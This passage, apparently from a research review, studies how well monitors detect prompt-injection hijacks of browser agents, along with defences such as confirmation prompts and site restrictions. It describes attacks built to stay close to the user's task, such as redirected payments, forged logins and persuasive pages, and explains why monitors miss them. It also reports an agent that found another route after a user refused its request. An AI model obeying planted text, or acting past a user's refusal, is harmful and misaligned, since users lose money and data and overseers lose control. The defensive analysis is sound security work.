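The monitor and the number of hijacks are the same in each row, but precision varies threefold. Lowering the base rate from 2 to 1 percent changes precision less than replacing all the ordinary sessions with hard negatives.

For a browser agent, the right mix of sessions depends on the user. Someone who mostly asks for summaries of news articles will produce few sessions that resemble an attack. Someone who runs a small business may ask the agent to pay new suppliers and send documents to strangers every day. The same monitor could raise false alerts occasionally for the first user and constantly for the second.

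The precision figures above exclude sessions in which the agent resisted an attack. The tool-count detector flagged 21.8 percent of these sessions, and they could outnumber real hijacks if agents encounter many planted instructions and ignore most of them. An alert on one might still interest an investigator, but it would not identify a hijacked agent.

*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector for agents that leak information after reading planted text in their stored memory. Its developers first measured false positives on the wrong sessions, ones in which an attack was present but the agent had not leaked anything. They then collected 4,360 harmless sessions in which agents drafted or sent a status email to a team. The detector flagged every agent in these sessions that consulted its memory before sending an email.

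When an agent looks up a deadline and emails it to colleagues, only the recipient's address distinguishes this from a leak, and the detector doesn't read addresses. Hijack B in the plumber example poses a similar problem.

### Unfamiliar tools

A monitor's error rates can also change when agents start using tools that were absent from its training data. Abbasi and colleagues measure this by tool coverage:

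tool coverage = tool calls whose tool appeared in training ÷ all tool calls

The researchers hid the names of some tools in the AgentDrift test, so that the detectors treated those tools as new, and left everything else unchanged. The table compares full coverage with none and includes a second version of the sequence network, which they trained with a random fifth of the tool names hidden.

| Detector | AUROC, all tools familiar | AUROC, none familiar | False positive rate, all familiar | False positive rate, none familiar |
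|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour detector | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28% | 28% |
| Tool-count detector | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19% | 66% |
| Sequence network | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 74% |
| Sequence network trained with hidden names | 0.943 | 0.794 | 5–7% | 5–7% |

The best of the three original detectors became the worst as the share of unfamiliar tool calls grew. Their ranking began to change when about half the calls were unfamiliar, so a company could be affected without replacing all its tools. With no familiar tools and a 2 percent base rate, fewer than 3 percent of the sequence network's alerts would be correct, even if it caught every hijack.

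The sequence network represents every unknown tool by the same set of numbers, but it never learned suitable values for them because its training data contained no unknown tools. These untrained numbers happened to push the network towards classifying sessions as hijacked. The tool-count detector had a similar fault because its training data included almost no sessions in which the counts for all known tools were zero. Hiding some tool names during training lets the network learn from unknown tools, which largely solved the problem without reducing its accuracy on familiar ones.

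AlignmentCheck needs no training on tool names, but it relies on their meaning. When the researchers hid every name, its AUROC with Llama fell from 0.856 to 0.765. Without names, the judge has less information about what a tool does, such as whether it reads a message or deletes it.

In a more realistic test, Abbasi and colleagues trained the detectors on four of AgentDrift's five areas and tested them on the fifth, which had entirely different tools. When they held out web browsing, the sequence network's AUROC on web sessions fell from 0.925 to 0.726, and the tool-count detector's fell from 0.927 to 0.862. The behaviour detector, which doesn't use tool names, stayed at about 0.89. AlignmentCheck with Llama reached 0.925 on the same sessions.

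The rebuilt DriftNet still ranked the web sessions well, with an AUROC of 0.904. But at the threshold set in training, its false positive rate rose from 0.1 percent across all of AgentDrift to 10.6 percent on the web sessions. If 2 percent of sessions were hijacked, only about 16 percent of its alerts would be right, even if it caught every hijacking. The false positive rate rose because legitimate web sessions scored higher than the legitimate sessions it had trained on, so the old threshold was too low for them. Untrained inputs can't explain the rise, because the rebuilt DriftNet represents a new tool name by its meaning.

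An operator could adjust the threshold using local sessions. The researchers tried this with 200 unlabelled sessions from each new area, setting the threshold to restore the original share of alerts. This cut the tool-count detector's average false positive rate from at least 50 percent to between 22 and 31 percent. But when 2 percent of sessions were hijacked, the sequence network caught only 12 to 27 percent of hijacks after the adjustment. Adjusting the threshold can reduce alerts to a number staff can handle, but it doesn't make the detector better at telling hijacked sessions from legitimate ones.

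How researchers split their data into training and test sets can hide this weakness. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compared a random split with one that kept all sessions of a task in the same set. The random split raised AUROC by up to 26 percentage points, because detectors could memorise which tools went with which task. On AgentDrift, the choice of split made no clear difference. All tasks in one area of AgentDrift share the same tools, so the test set still contained only tools that the detectors had seen in training.

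### From AgentDrift to AgentDojo

Abbasi and colleagues trained their detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on AgentDojo, where only 7 of the 67 tools also appear in AgentDrift. They also trained copies of the detectors on AgentDojo and tested these on held-out AgentDojo tasks, to check that its hijacks were detectable at all.

| Detector | AUROC on AgentDojo after training on AgentDrift | AUROC after training on AgentDojo |
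|---|---|---|
| Behaviour detector | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Tool-count detector | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Sequence network | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Rebuilt DriftNet | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Word counter | 0.520 | 0.996 |

After training on AgentDrift, every detector performed about as well as chance. The tool-count detector flagged 22.4 percent of the legitimate sessions and 22.5 percent of the hijacked ones, so its alerts did not help distinguish between them. The word counter flagged nothing. The last column shows that most of these detectors could find hijacks in AgentDojo when trained on similar sessions, though the behaviour detector was weak even then.

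AlignmentCheck did much better. Without training on either collection, it had an AUROC of 0.930 with Llama and 0.934 with Claude. Its alerts would still be mostly false at a 2 percent base rate:

| | Hijacked sessions flagged | Legitimate sessions flagged | Precision at a 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignmentCheck with Llama | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

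The two models have almost the same AUROC and recall, but Claude raises far fewer false alerts, so its precision is three times as high. The 32 percent precision is a rough estimate because it depends on about 15 false alerts among 392 legitimate sessions, and the statistical uncertainty ranges from 20 to 59 percent. Claude triggered some of the alerts by refusing to judge a session, which AlignmentCheck counts as a flag.

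The advantage didn't carry over to AgentDrift, where AlignmentCheck with Claude flagged 31.3 percent of legitimate sessions and had a precision of only 5.4 percent. An operator therefore can't assume that a model that works well on one set of tasks will work well on another.

AlignmentCheck was also fairly good at distinguishing successful hijacks from failed attempts. It raised alerts in 21.2 percent of the AgentDojo sessions where the attack failed when using Llama and 6.3 percent when using Claude, compared with 30.8 percent for the word counter trained on AgentDojo. These figures may somewhat overstate how well AlignmentCheck would do elsewhere, because Meta had tested it on AgentDojo and may have refined its instructions based on the results.

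### Near-perfect scores and how the data were made

The word counter had an AUROC of 0.999 when trained and tested on AgentDrift and 0.996 when trained and tested on AgentDojo, but 0.520 when trained on one and tested on the other. If it had learned to recognize what a hijacked agent does, it should have scored higher on the dataset it wasn't trained on.

In AgentDrift, the word counter learned the vocabulary that the generator used for each type of session. Pinjari and Saint-Germain advise researchers to replace names and companies with placeholders, but when Abbasi and colleagues did this, the word counter's AUROC changed by at most 0.001.

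In AgentDojo, the word counter mostly learned to recognise the attack text, which reuses a few fixed phrases. At least one of five phrases appears in 99.6 percent of the hijacked sessions and in none of the sessions without an attack. A rule that searched for these phrases would separate these two groups with an AUROC of 0.998. But the phrases also appear in 94.7 percent of the sessions in which the attack failed, so the rule could detect attacks but hardly distinguish successful ones from failed ones. It would also miss planted text written in other words.

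Prompt classifiers can use a similar shortcut in testing. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) combines 18 sets of prompts, many of which contain only malicious or only harmless examples, so a classifier can score well by recognising which set a prompt came from. Testing it on a set left out of its training removes this advantage. According to Abbasi and colleagues' account of that work, ordinary testing overstated AUROC by 8 to 16.5 percentage points.

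The larger drop from AgentDrift to AgentDojo could have several causes because the two collections differ in their tools, tasks, attacks and definition of a successful hijack. Abbasi and colleagues can't say which difference matters most. AlignmentCheck may have transferred because it compares each action with the user's request, which has the same meaning in both collections. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it.

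### What the study left untested

Abbasi and colleagues scored sessions after they had finished, so their recall figures include hijacks that would be caught only after the money had gone. They didn't test whether the detectors could raise an alert before the harmful action, when less of the session would be available.

The attackers in both collections didn't know about the detectors or adapt to them. Some detectors also rely on measurements an attacker can influence, such as the length of the text a tool returns. Precision would be lower against attackers who learned to avoid alerts.

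The AgentDojo recordings come from GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all of which are now old. GPT-4o accounts for 81 percent of the hijacked sessions. Newer agents may resist more of these attacks, which would lower the base rate, and may behave differently when an attack succeeds.

Neither collection contains live browser traffic. AgentDrift's web sessions are synthetic, and AgentDojo's agents call named tools instead of clicking and typing on real pages. The study also tested a rebuilt DriftNet and only one part of Meta's LlamaFirewall, so its figures don't measure either system as its developers would run it. The study gives good evidence that a high score on one collection can't be trusted elsewhere, but its precision figures don't predict what share of alerts would be right for a particular browser agent.

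### Measuring false alerts on real traffic

Some figures from real use exist for Claude Code, a coding agent. The blog gu-log (2026) relays Anthropic's results for Claude Code's auto mode, which checks the agent's actions so that users don't have to approve each one. The first stage of the check can run alone, and the full version adds further checking.

| | First stage alone | Full check |
|---|---|---|
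| Harmless actions flagged, out of 10,000 real ones | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Data thefts missed, out of 1,000 synthetic ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |
| Precision at one theft per 1,000 actions (calculated) | 1% | 19% |

The full check misses three times as many thefts, but its alerts would be far more useful, which illustrates Axelsson's point about false alarms. It also missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted. None of these involved a hijack, so they don't show how well the check would catch planted instructions.

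If the errors were independent, a false-positive rate of 0.4 percent per action would produce at least one false alert in 7.7 percent of legitimate sessions with 20 actions.

The company that runs a browser agent could measure its monitor's false positive rate in much the same way. If hijacks are rare, almost every session in ordinary traffic is legitimate, so the share the monitor flags is close to its false positive rate. Reviewers could also check a sample of the alerts to estimate precision directly.

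You couldn't use the total number of alerts to work out how many sessions were hijacked. The tool-count detector would flag about 192 of every 1,000 sessions if none were hijacked. If one were hijacked, the total would rise by less than one on average. A busy week of holiday bookings could easily change it by more than that.

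## Can a monitor catch a hijack whose actions fit the task?

Better training data and thresholds would improve many monitors, but neither helps if hijacked and normal sessions leave the same log. In hijack B, only the account number is wrong. There is a simple mathematical limit on how often a monitor can catch such a hijack, and it depends on how much the two kinds of log differ.

### The limit

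Take all the sessions in which a user asks an agent to pay a bill. Some logs are more likely to come from honest sessions, and others from hijacked ones. The total variation distance measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. For any set of logs, we can subtract the share of honest sessions whose logs fall in the set from the share of hijacked sessions whose logs do:

distance = the largest such difference over all possible sets of logs

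The distance is 0 if both kinds of session produce every log equally often, and 1 if no log could come from both. The limit is:

recall − false positive rate ≤ distance

The proof is short:

1. A monitor that answers yes or no divides all possible logs into those it flags and those it passes.
2. Its recall is the share of hijacked sessions whose logs are in the flagged set. Its false positive rate is the share of honest sessions whose logs are in that set.
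3. Recall minus the false positive rate is therefore one of the differences in the definition, so it can't be larger than the largest of them.

The limit also applies to a monitor that sometimes decides at random, because such a monitor is a mixture of yes-or-no monitors. The best possible monitor reaches the limit by flagging every log that is more likely to come from a hijacked session than from an honest one.

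Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, proves the same result for balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of honest sessions that pass:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ × distance

The proof doesn't depend on how the monitor works, so the limit applies to both a word counter and the most capable language model if they read the same log. *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) showed the same limit in intrusion detection, where an attacker could disguise a break-in to avoid detection.

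### Distances of 0 and 0.3

If the log records only the type and site of each action, hijack B and the honest payment produce identical logs, and the distance is 0. A monitor with a false positive rate of 1 percent can then catch at most 1 percent of these hijacks, the same share it would catch by flagging one session in 100 at random. An alert would give an investigator no evidence of a hijack, since if one payment in 1,000 were hijacked, one alert in 1,000 would be correct.

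Now suppose that 30 percent of hijacks leave an entry that no honest session would leave, and that the rest look exactly like honest sessions. The distance is 0.3. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the limit is:

recall ≤ 0.01 + 0.3 = 0.31

The best monitor comes very close to this. It flags the 30 percent of hijacks with the unusual entry, and then flags 1 percent of the remaining logs at random, so it also catches 1 percent of the other hijacks:

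recall = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.307

If one payment in 1,000 were hijacked, about 3 percent of this monitor's alerts would be correct. Lowering the threshold would not help much. The limit implies that a monitor that caught 80 percent of the hijacks would also flag at least half of the legitimate payments, and in this example it would flag 71 percent.

### Adding a payee list

A more detailed log, such as one that includes the text of the plumber's email, can increase the distance. But if the attacker forged the whole invoice, even a full log may show only an ordinary invoice and a matching payment.

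A monitor can better distinguish this payment from an honest one if it has a list of accounts the user has paid before. As a made-up example, suppose 90 percent of the user's honest bill payments go to accounts on the list, and the attacker's account is never on it. A monitor that flags every payment to a new account would have 100 percent recall and a 10 percent false positive rate, so the distance is now at least 0.9, even though the agent took the same actions as before.

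The list is less useful to someone who pays many new people. If only 40 percent of their payments go to listed accounts, the same rule has a false positive rate of 60 percent, and the difference falls to 0.4. The rule would also miss an attacker the user had paid before, such as a dishonest former supplier.

Even at a distance of 0.9, most alerts can still be false. If one in 1,000 bill payments were hijacked, the first user's monitor would raise about 100 false alerts for every correct one.

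A defender can also add information in other ways, such as re-running the agent with a changed request or a rewritten page. *SwarmReconGuard* (2026) studies groups of agents that explore a system together while each looks harmless. According to the paper, when harmful and harmless behaviour look identical, the defender can add context (such as stronger authorisation), reduce what the system discloses, or accept some loss.

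### Having the fact and using it

Xu tested how well language models use the information they receive. Each model monitored short exchanges in which a customer asked for a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and an assistant supplied one. In half of the exchanges, the assistant gave another customer's detail by mistake, and the model had to detect the leak.

In one version, the correct and leaked details were drawn at random from the same small set of plausible values. The distance was 0, and all nine models performed at about chance, as the limit requires. In another version, the leaked detail was of the wrong kind, such as a blood type given as an address. The distance was 1. A 20-line program caught every leak with no false alarms, but the models' balanced accuracy averaged 60.9 percent. When Xu told seven of the models to check whether the detail was of the right kind, their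 average rose from 58.9 to 83.8 percent.

Xu also gave some of the models the customer's true detail, which is similar to giving a monitor the payee list.

| What the model received | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| The exchange alone | 50.5% |
| The exchange and the true detail | 68.2% |
| The exchange, the true detail and a rule for comparing them | 100% |

In both of the last two rows, the six models had all the information they needed, but they often failed to use it without the rule. An operator who adds a payee list should therefore also specify the comparison, which an ordinary program can carry out without a language model. Xu's models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are now old, and newer models may make the comparison unprompted.

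In Xu's test, the models could also reply that they were unable to verify the detail, but they did so in only 12.6 percent of the cases where that was the right answer. One model approved 98 percent of the leaks, while another blocked 81 percent of the harmless exchanges. A monitor that approves a payment may therefore simply have had no evidence either way.

Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) found a similar gap in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, a study of ordinary failures. They had AI agents write programs for tasks such as playing arcade games, and checks to detect when those programs stopped working. They then changed the environment so that many of the programs failed. In the game Seaquest, checks written by OpenAI's Codex missed 52 percent of 168 failures. When the researchers compared the output of the same checks with records of 20 normal runs, the checks missed 15 percent and raised no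 more false alarms than before. Again, much of the improvement came from having something to compare the log with.

### A forged login step

Some attacks disguise a harmful step as part of the task. Guo and colleagues tested one such attack, LoginTrap, on copies of 80 web pages with 1,175 ordinary tasks, such as finding or comparing information. Each page made it appear that the agent had to log in before continuing. The attacker controlled the login page, and an attack succeeded if the agent entered the user's private details, which were synthetic in these tests.

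The open-source agent Browser Use reached the forged login in an average of 93 percent of sessions and gave away private details in 86 percent, across four models (GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2). With three different agents running on GPT-4o, the attack's success rate ranged from 68 to 89 percent. These rates may be lower with newer models.

Guo and colleagues labelled the outcomes using records of clicks, page visits and form entries, without the agents' reasoning. They could do this because they knew in advance which login was forged. For a monitor without that knowledge, the same records would show an agent clicking "Log in", opening a form and filling it in, which many legitimate sites require.

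Most people don't need to log in to compare hotel prices, so if that is all the user asked for, a login is some evidence of a hijack. It isn't proof, because some sites show prices only to users who have logged in. A list of sites where the user has an account would help more than the request does, since it would serve the same purpose as the payee list.

A monitor would also have a short time to act after an agent clicks the forged login. The user's details haven't yet left the browser at that point, so an inline monitor could still prevent the loss. Some agents clicked the login but then left the form incomplete or went back to the original task.

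### Pages that persuade

Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Bots Take the Bait*, tested a wider range of deceptive pages. They call these attacks social engineering rather than prompt injection, because the pages contain persuasion instead of commands that override the user's instructions. The two kinds of attack can look the same in the action log.

The researchers built 500 tasks covering shopping, job applications, travel planning, surveys and email. The attacker wanted the agent to grant an unnecessary permission, download an unsafe file, or disclose personal or financial details. Five open-source agents, all using GPT-4o, fell for an average of 67.5 percent of the attacks, with individual rates ranging from 62.6 to 72.0 percent.

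Attacks were more successful when they fitted the user's goal.

| Attacker's aim | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Conflicted with the user's goal | 53–55% |
| Seemed consistent with the goal but went too far | 72–75% |
| Matched the goal, on a page that contradicted known facts | 81% |

Agents most often follow the attacks that depart least from the task, and these are the hardest to catch with a monitor that looks for departures.

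Wu and colleagues judged whether an attack had succeeded by checking the agent's log of planned actions for entries they had marked in advance, such as a particular card number typed into a form. A monitor without such marks would find it hard to recognise the attack. If a survey asks for a bank card number in its last field, the agent stays on the right site and fills in the form the user asked it to complete, so a log of clicks and addresses would look the same as for a legitimate survey. A monitor would need the field's label and the typed text to notice that a survey shouldn't require a card number.

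### Checking the page and the purpose

To reduce these attacks, the researchers built Supervisor, which makes two checks before the agent acts. The first compares claims on the page with facts in the user's background information. For example, if the user is writing to hr@company.com, it should catch a recipient address of hrs@company.com. The second uses the user's request to determine which actions the agent may take and how sensitive the information it enters may be.

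Supervisor reduced the attacks' success rate by an average of 78.1 percent compared with the agents without it. On 500 ordinary tasks, the share completed fell from 81.7 to 79.0 percent, and tasks took 7.7 percent longer on average. In a sample of 100 attack tasks, about 17 percent of attacks still succeeded, and this rate was almost the same for all seven models the researchers tried as the checker. More capable models did no better, as we would expect if the checker lacked some of the facts it needed.

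Supervisor's results also depend on how the test supplied those facts. In three fifths of the attack tasks, the background information contradicted the deceptive page. For one job application, the background information said that the official process required no sensitive information, so a request for an ID number was clearly wrong. Few users would tell a browser agent that before asking it to apply for a job.

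Wu and colleagues examined 50 attacks that Supervisor missed. In some, it overlooked a contradiction on a page with a lot of text. In others, the request was too vague, such as "complete the form", so Supervisor allowed private details that the user might not have wanted to share. It also misjudged some information, including an office address that it treated as harmless.

In hijack B, Supervisor could catch the wrong account number if the background information included the plumber's real one. Otherwise, the page would not contradict anything in the background information, and a payment would clearly be within the scope of the request.

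### Which hijacks are easiest to detect?

The examples so far can be put in order of how visible the hijack is, starting with the easiest to detect.

| Type of hijack | Example | What would help a monitor detect it |
|---|---|---|
| New destination | Hijack A sends the user's mail to a strange site | The addresses and typed text in the log, and the user's request |
| Familiar site, unneeded action | Atlas messages every WhatsApp contact | The user's request |
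| Needed action, altered details | Hijack B pays account 9038 | An outside fact, such as the payee list |
| Biased choice or summary, no wrong action | The agent recommends an attacker's hotel | An independent comparison of the hotels |

The order is approximate, since a visit to a new site may be less suspicious than an unneeded message on a familiar one. LoginTrap is mostly an unneeded action, but it is harder to detect when the site might really require a login.

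Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, draw a related distinction between attacks that change which tools an agent uses and attacks that change only the content of its actions or answers. Hijack A and the WhatsApp messages are of the first kind, and hijack B and the hotel recommendation are of the second. Chang and colleagues also stress that the same sentence can be an attack or a legitimate instruction, depending on what the user asked for. Most of the nine test collections they examined covered only a small range of possible attacks, so a monitor's score may be a poor guide to how well it catches the types its test left out.

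A biased recommendation is especially hard to detect in a single log, because an uncompromised agent might recommend the same hotel as a hijacked one, and two uncompromised agents might recommend different hotels. Suppose an uncompromised agent recommends the attacker's hotel in 30 percent of sessions and a hijacked agent recommends it in 90 percent. A monitor that flags every recommendation of that hotel has a recall of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 30 percent. Building this monitor also requires knowing which hotel the attacker is promoting.

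Many sessions provide better evidence than one. Xu shows that, when there are two possible outcomes, the number of runs needed to detect a difference is inversely proportional to the square of that difference. Halving the bias therefore requires about four times as many runs to detect it. An agent's operator might notice across thousands of users that the agent has started to favour one hotel, but a user with one recommendation could not.

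### How often agents follow task-like instructions

In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that resist obvious attacks also resist ones that stay close to the task. In one example, the user wants to schedule a monthly payment of 50 on 1 April. An attack unrelated to the task changes the user's password, while a task-like attack moves the payment to 2 April or raises it to 51.

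The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on tasks from AgentDojo. "Error" means the result was incorrect, and "harm" means it met a separate definition of harmful behaviour.

| Model | Unrelated aim | Task-like error | Task-like harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 32.4% | 5.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.9% | 32.2% | 8.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 16.4% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5% | 10.9% | 4.1% |
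| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% | 7.5% | 2.8% |

The models were much more likely to introduce an error that fit the task than to pursue an unrelated aim. The same was true when they answered questions and summarised documents, where the attack may change only what the user reads. In these cases, GPT-5.6 Sol followed an unrelated instruction 0.4 percent of the time but gave the incorrect answer the attacker wanted 33.0 percent of the time. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 2.4 and 19.2 percent.

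The comparison has some weaknesses. The model that wrote the task-like attacks knew the user's request and the correct answer, which a real attacker often wouldn't know. The success criteria also differed on the agent tasks, where a task-like attack could succeed as soon as the agent made the wrong tool call, but an unrelated attack had to produce a particular effect in the simulated environment.

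### Do hijacks that fit the task do less harm?

An attacker who has to stay within the user's task has fewer options. Hijack B, for example, works only if the user has a bill to pay. One could argue that a monitor has mostly succeeded once it limits attackers to hijacks like this.

The results from Gong and colleagues partly support this argument. For all seven models they tested, task-like harm was less common than task-like error, both on AgentDojo and on a second collection of agent tasks. But it was more common than success with an unrelated aim. The harmful category is also broad. It includes raising a payment from 50 to 51, which costs the user very little, and deleting a software project the user wanted to mark as a favourite, which a monitor that has access to the request should detect.

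A monitor could change which attack an attacker chooses. In an invented example, one attack empties a bank account of £5,000 and another redirects a £240 invoice. The monitor stops most of the obvious £5,000 thefts but can't distinguish the redirected invoice from an honest payment, so the attacker may choose the invoice.

| | Empty the account | Redirect the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the attack succeeds | £5,000 | £240 |
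| Chance that the agent obeys | 2% | 6% |
| Average loss per attempt without a monitor | £100 | £14.40 |
| Share of attacks the monitor stops | 95% | 1% |
| Average loss per attempt with the monitor | £5 | £14.26 |

Without a monitor, the attacker would do better by trying to empty the account, which causes an average loss of £100. Adding the monitor makes redirecting the invoice the more profitable attack, and the average loss falls to about £14. The monitor is clearly worthwhile, even though it hardly ever catches the redirected invoice.

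The average loss depends on the size of the invoice. If the user asked the agent to pay a £40,000 deposit on a house, redirecting the payment would cost the user an average of £2,400 per attempt at the same 6% success rate. An attacker who stays within the task is limited to what the task involves, but that may include a large payment.

The argument also fails when the agent gives away access that can outlast the session, such as a permission or a password. In Wu and colleagues' tests, attacks that asked for an unnecessary permission succeeded 80.9 percent of the time, more often than any other kind. An attacker who obtains a password through a forged login can sign in later from another computer, where their actions don't have to fit the user's task and won't appear in the agent's log.

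## What prevents harm when the monitor misses a hijack?

A monitor can miss a hijack or raise its alert after the agent has acted. The damage then depends on what the agent was able to do and how much of it the user can still reverse.

### How long can the user undo an action?

*What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) classifies the effects of browser actions by whether they can be undone. A change confined to the page on the screen is reversible, but a request sent to a website's server is not. Submitting a form or opening a new page could be either, depending on what the site does next.

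Typing can also be irreversible. Iqbal counts text typed into another company's embedded form as an external effect, because that company can read it. The attacker in hijack A owns the whole page, so a script there could copy the user's mail as the agent types it at step 5. A monitor that waits for the click on "Submit" at step 6 may act too late.

The table compares three common actions. The times are approximate because services differ.

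| Action | How long the user can undo it | What an alert after the session can still achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Sent message | Briefly, if the service allows it, and only until someone reads it | The user can warn the recipient and change any password the message revealed |
| Payment | Until the bank sends the money; after that, the bank can only try to recover it | The user can cancel a scheduled payment or report the fraud before the money moves on |
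| Changed setting | As long as the user controls the account | The user can change it back and stop any harm that is still going on |

A late alert helps most when the hijacked agent has changed a setting that keeps causing harm. Suppose the agent makes the user's mailbox forward a copy of every new message to the attacker, and the user receives 48 messages a day. The attacker has about two messages if the alert comes after an hour, and 1,440 if it comes after 30 days. The user can't get those copies back, but turning off forwarding keeps later messages from the attacker.

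Some hijacks finish before anyone could read an alert. Iqbal describes a test in which researchers asked Comet to buy an Apple Watch from a fake Walmart shop. In some runs, Comet entered the saved address and card details without asking and completed the purchase within seconds. The user could still cancel the card to prevent further purchases.

### Asking the user first

A user who follows Chrome's work log can pause the agent, take over or stop the task. This helps only while somebody is watching, so Chrome also asks for confirmation at certain points. Parker describes three:

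- before the agent opens a sensitive site, such as a bank or a medical service, which Chrome checks against a fixed list;
- before it signs in with a password saved in Google Password Manager, which the model can't read directly;
- before a payment, a message or another consequential action, when the agent "will try to pause" and ask for permission or leave the last step to the user.

The list works regardless of the model's output. The pause before consequential actions is less reliable because the system first has to recognise that an action is consequential. In hijack B, Chrome should ask the user before opening the bank's site and again before paying. The user can't detect the hijack from the first request, since they do want the agent to go to the bank. The second request helps if the user checks the account number and knows the right one.

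OpenAI's agents also ask before sending an email or completing a purchase. ChatGPT agent's Watch Mode relies on the user to supervise sensitive work. Before it was retired, Atlas offered a logged-out mode, which let the agent browse without the user's accounts. An agent with no logins can't message the user's WhatsApp contacts, however persuasive the planted text, but it also can't read the plumber's email or pay him. OpenAI therefore suggests that the user sign in only to the sites the task needs.

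### Do people notice a hijack?

The most direct evidence comes from *Invisible Ink Threats* (2026), which tested attacks whose goals resemble steps of the user's task. When an agent asked for confirmation of a malicious step, a language model playing a novice user approved it in 73.5 to 83.3 percent of cases. Three people without expertise answered the same questions and approved 77.1, 68.5 and 74.3 percent of the steps.

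All three people approved most of the attacks, though three is far too few to estimate how the public would behave. The agents had often recognised that something was wrong, and one checked with the user on 75.8 percent of the suspicious operations. GPT-5.1 asked least often, at 36.4 percent, yet the success rate of attacks on it rose the most when a user was there to answer. The user's approval seems to have removed any doubt the agent had. The study attributes the approvals to the lack of evidence available to the user, because a non-expert has no reason to refuse a step that looks like part of the task.

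A larger study could use the design of *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of manipulative web pages. Each participant did eight tasks alone and oversaw recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing another eight. Participants let the video play to show approval and skipped to show disagreement. The researchers didn't tell them that the study was about manipulation, which matters because people who expect an attack will look for one.

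Outside experiments, many users don't review requests at all. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, for instance because the user had switched off the prompts to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. Some reports fall into both groups. These are reports of things that went wrong, so they don't show how often review works.

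An agent may continue another way after a user refuses its request. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, this happened to one interviewee who had refused several requests. The interviewee could no longer tell whether the agent was staying within the intended limit.

Asking a reviewer to approve actions more often can also make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues this using a model of a reviewer who tires, not tests on people. In an invented example, one system refers half of all hijacks to a reviewer, along with a few legitimate actions. The reviewer is alert enough to reject 60 percent of the hijacks referred, which stops 30 percent of all hijacks. Another system refers 500 actions a day, including every hijack, and its exhausted reviewer stops only 5 percent of the hijacks.

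hijacks stopped by the selective system = 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%

hijacks stopped by the system that asks about everything = 1 × 0.05 = 5%

An employer can check whether its reviewers are still paying attention by planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the reviewers miss, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests.

Better confirmation prompts should also help. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that each prompt show whether the user could recover from the action, with stronger warnings when recovery would be difficult. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) addresses the accuracy of prompts. The confirmation box is the user's only view of the action, but in many designs its text comes from the model or the page, so an attacker can influence it. In hijack B, such a box might show "Pay the plumber £240", while a box filled in from the bank's form would show "£240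 to account 9038". The user would still have to check the account number against a reliable record, but it would be the number of the account about to receive the money.

### Chrome's limits on sites

A browser can also restrict the agent without anyone having to recognise an attack. Chrome does this with Agent Origin Sets. For each task, a gating function sorts the relevant origins into those the agent may only read and those where it may also click and type. Data from either group can go only to the writable origins. The gating function doesn't receive web content, so planted text can't influence it directly. Chrome also restricts addresses written by the model to known public ones, because an address can carry private data to an attacker's server.

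For the plumber's invoice, the writable set should contain the mailbox and the bank. Hijack A then fails at step 4 because the strange site isn't in the set. But the gate has to judge which sites are relevant, and it could wrongly include an attacker's site that looked like a billing service. Hijack B uses only permitted sites, so the sets don't stop it.

Parker gives no figure for how many tasks users lose to the restrictions. The version Chrome launched tracked only the writable set, so it limited where a hijacked agent could act but not what it could read. Google launched it this way because it wanted to learn how the restrictions affected real tasks before tightening them.

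Another weakness is that one origin can contain text from many authors. The full design hides embedded frames from unrelated origins, such as adverts. But a site may also run another company's script, which can write directly into the site's page, and the browser treats what the script writes as the site's own. Iqbal found that, on 1,270 real pages, this method of attribution missed 58.7 percent of the elements that third parties had created or changed.

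### Comet's block on local files

Perplexity responded to the calendar attack on Comet with a narrower rule that bars the agent from opening files on the user's computer. If the browser enforces the rule outside the model, even convincing planted text can't make the agent read those files through the browser. The agent can no longer do tasks that require opening a local document, but ordinary browsing is unaffected.

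The rule protects only local files, not passwords in an online account, which the agent took in another version of the same attack. Hijacks A and B never touch a local file, so both would go ahead.

### Hiding untrusted text from the agent

Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, keep the planted instruction away from the agent altogether. Their method has four steps:

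1. The site's owner marks the parts of each page that hold content the owner can't vouch for, such as reviews and messages.
2. Software replaces these parts with labelled placeholders before the agent receives the page.
3. If the agent needs a fact from a hidden part, it sends a question to a separate model that can read that part but can't act.
4. The answer must be a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list. The software rejects anything else.

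An attacker may completely control the separate model's answer, but a number or a date can't contain an instruction to visit a website. The guarantee that planted text can't give the agent new instructions holds only if the site's owner is honest and the marking is complete.

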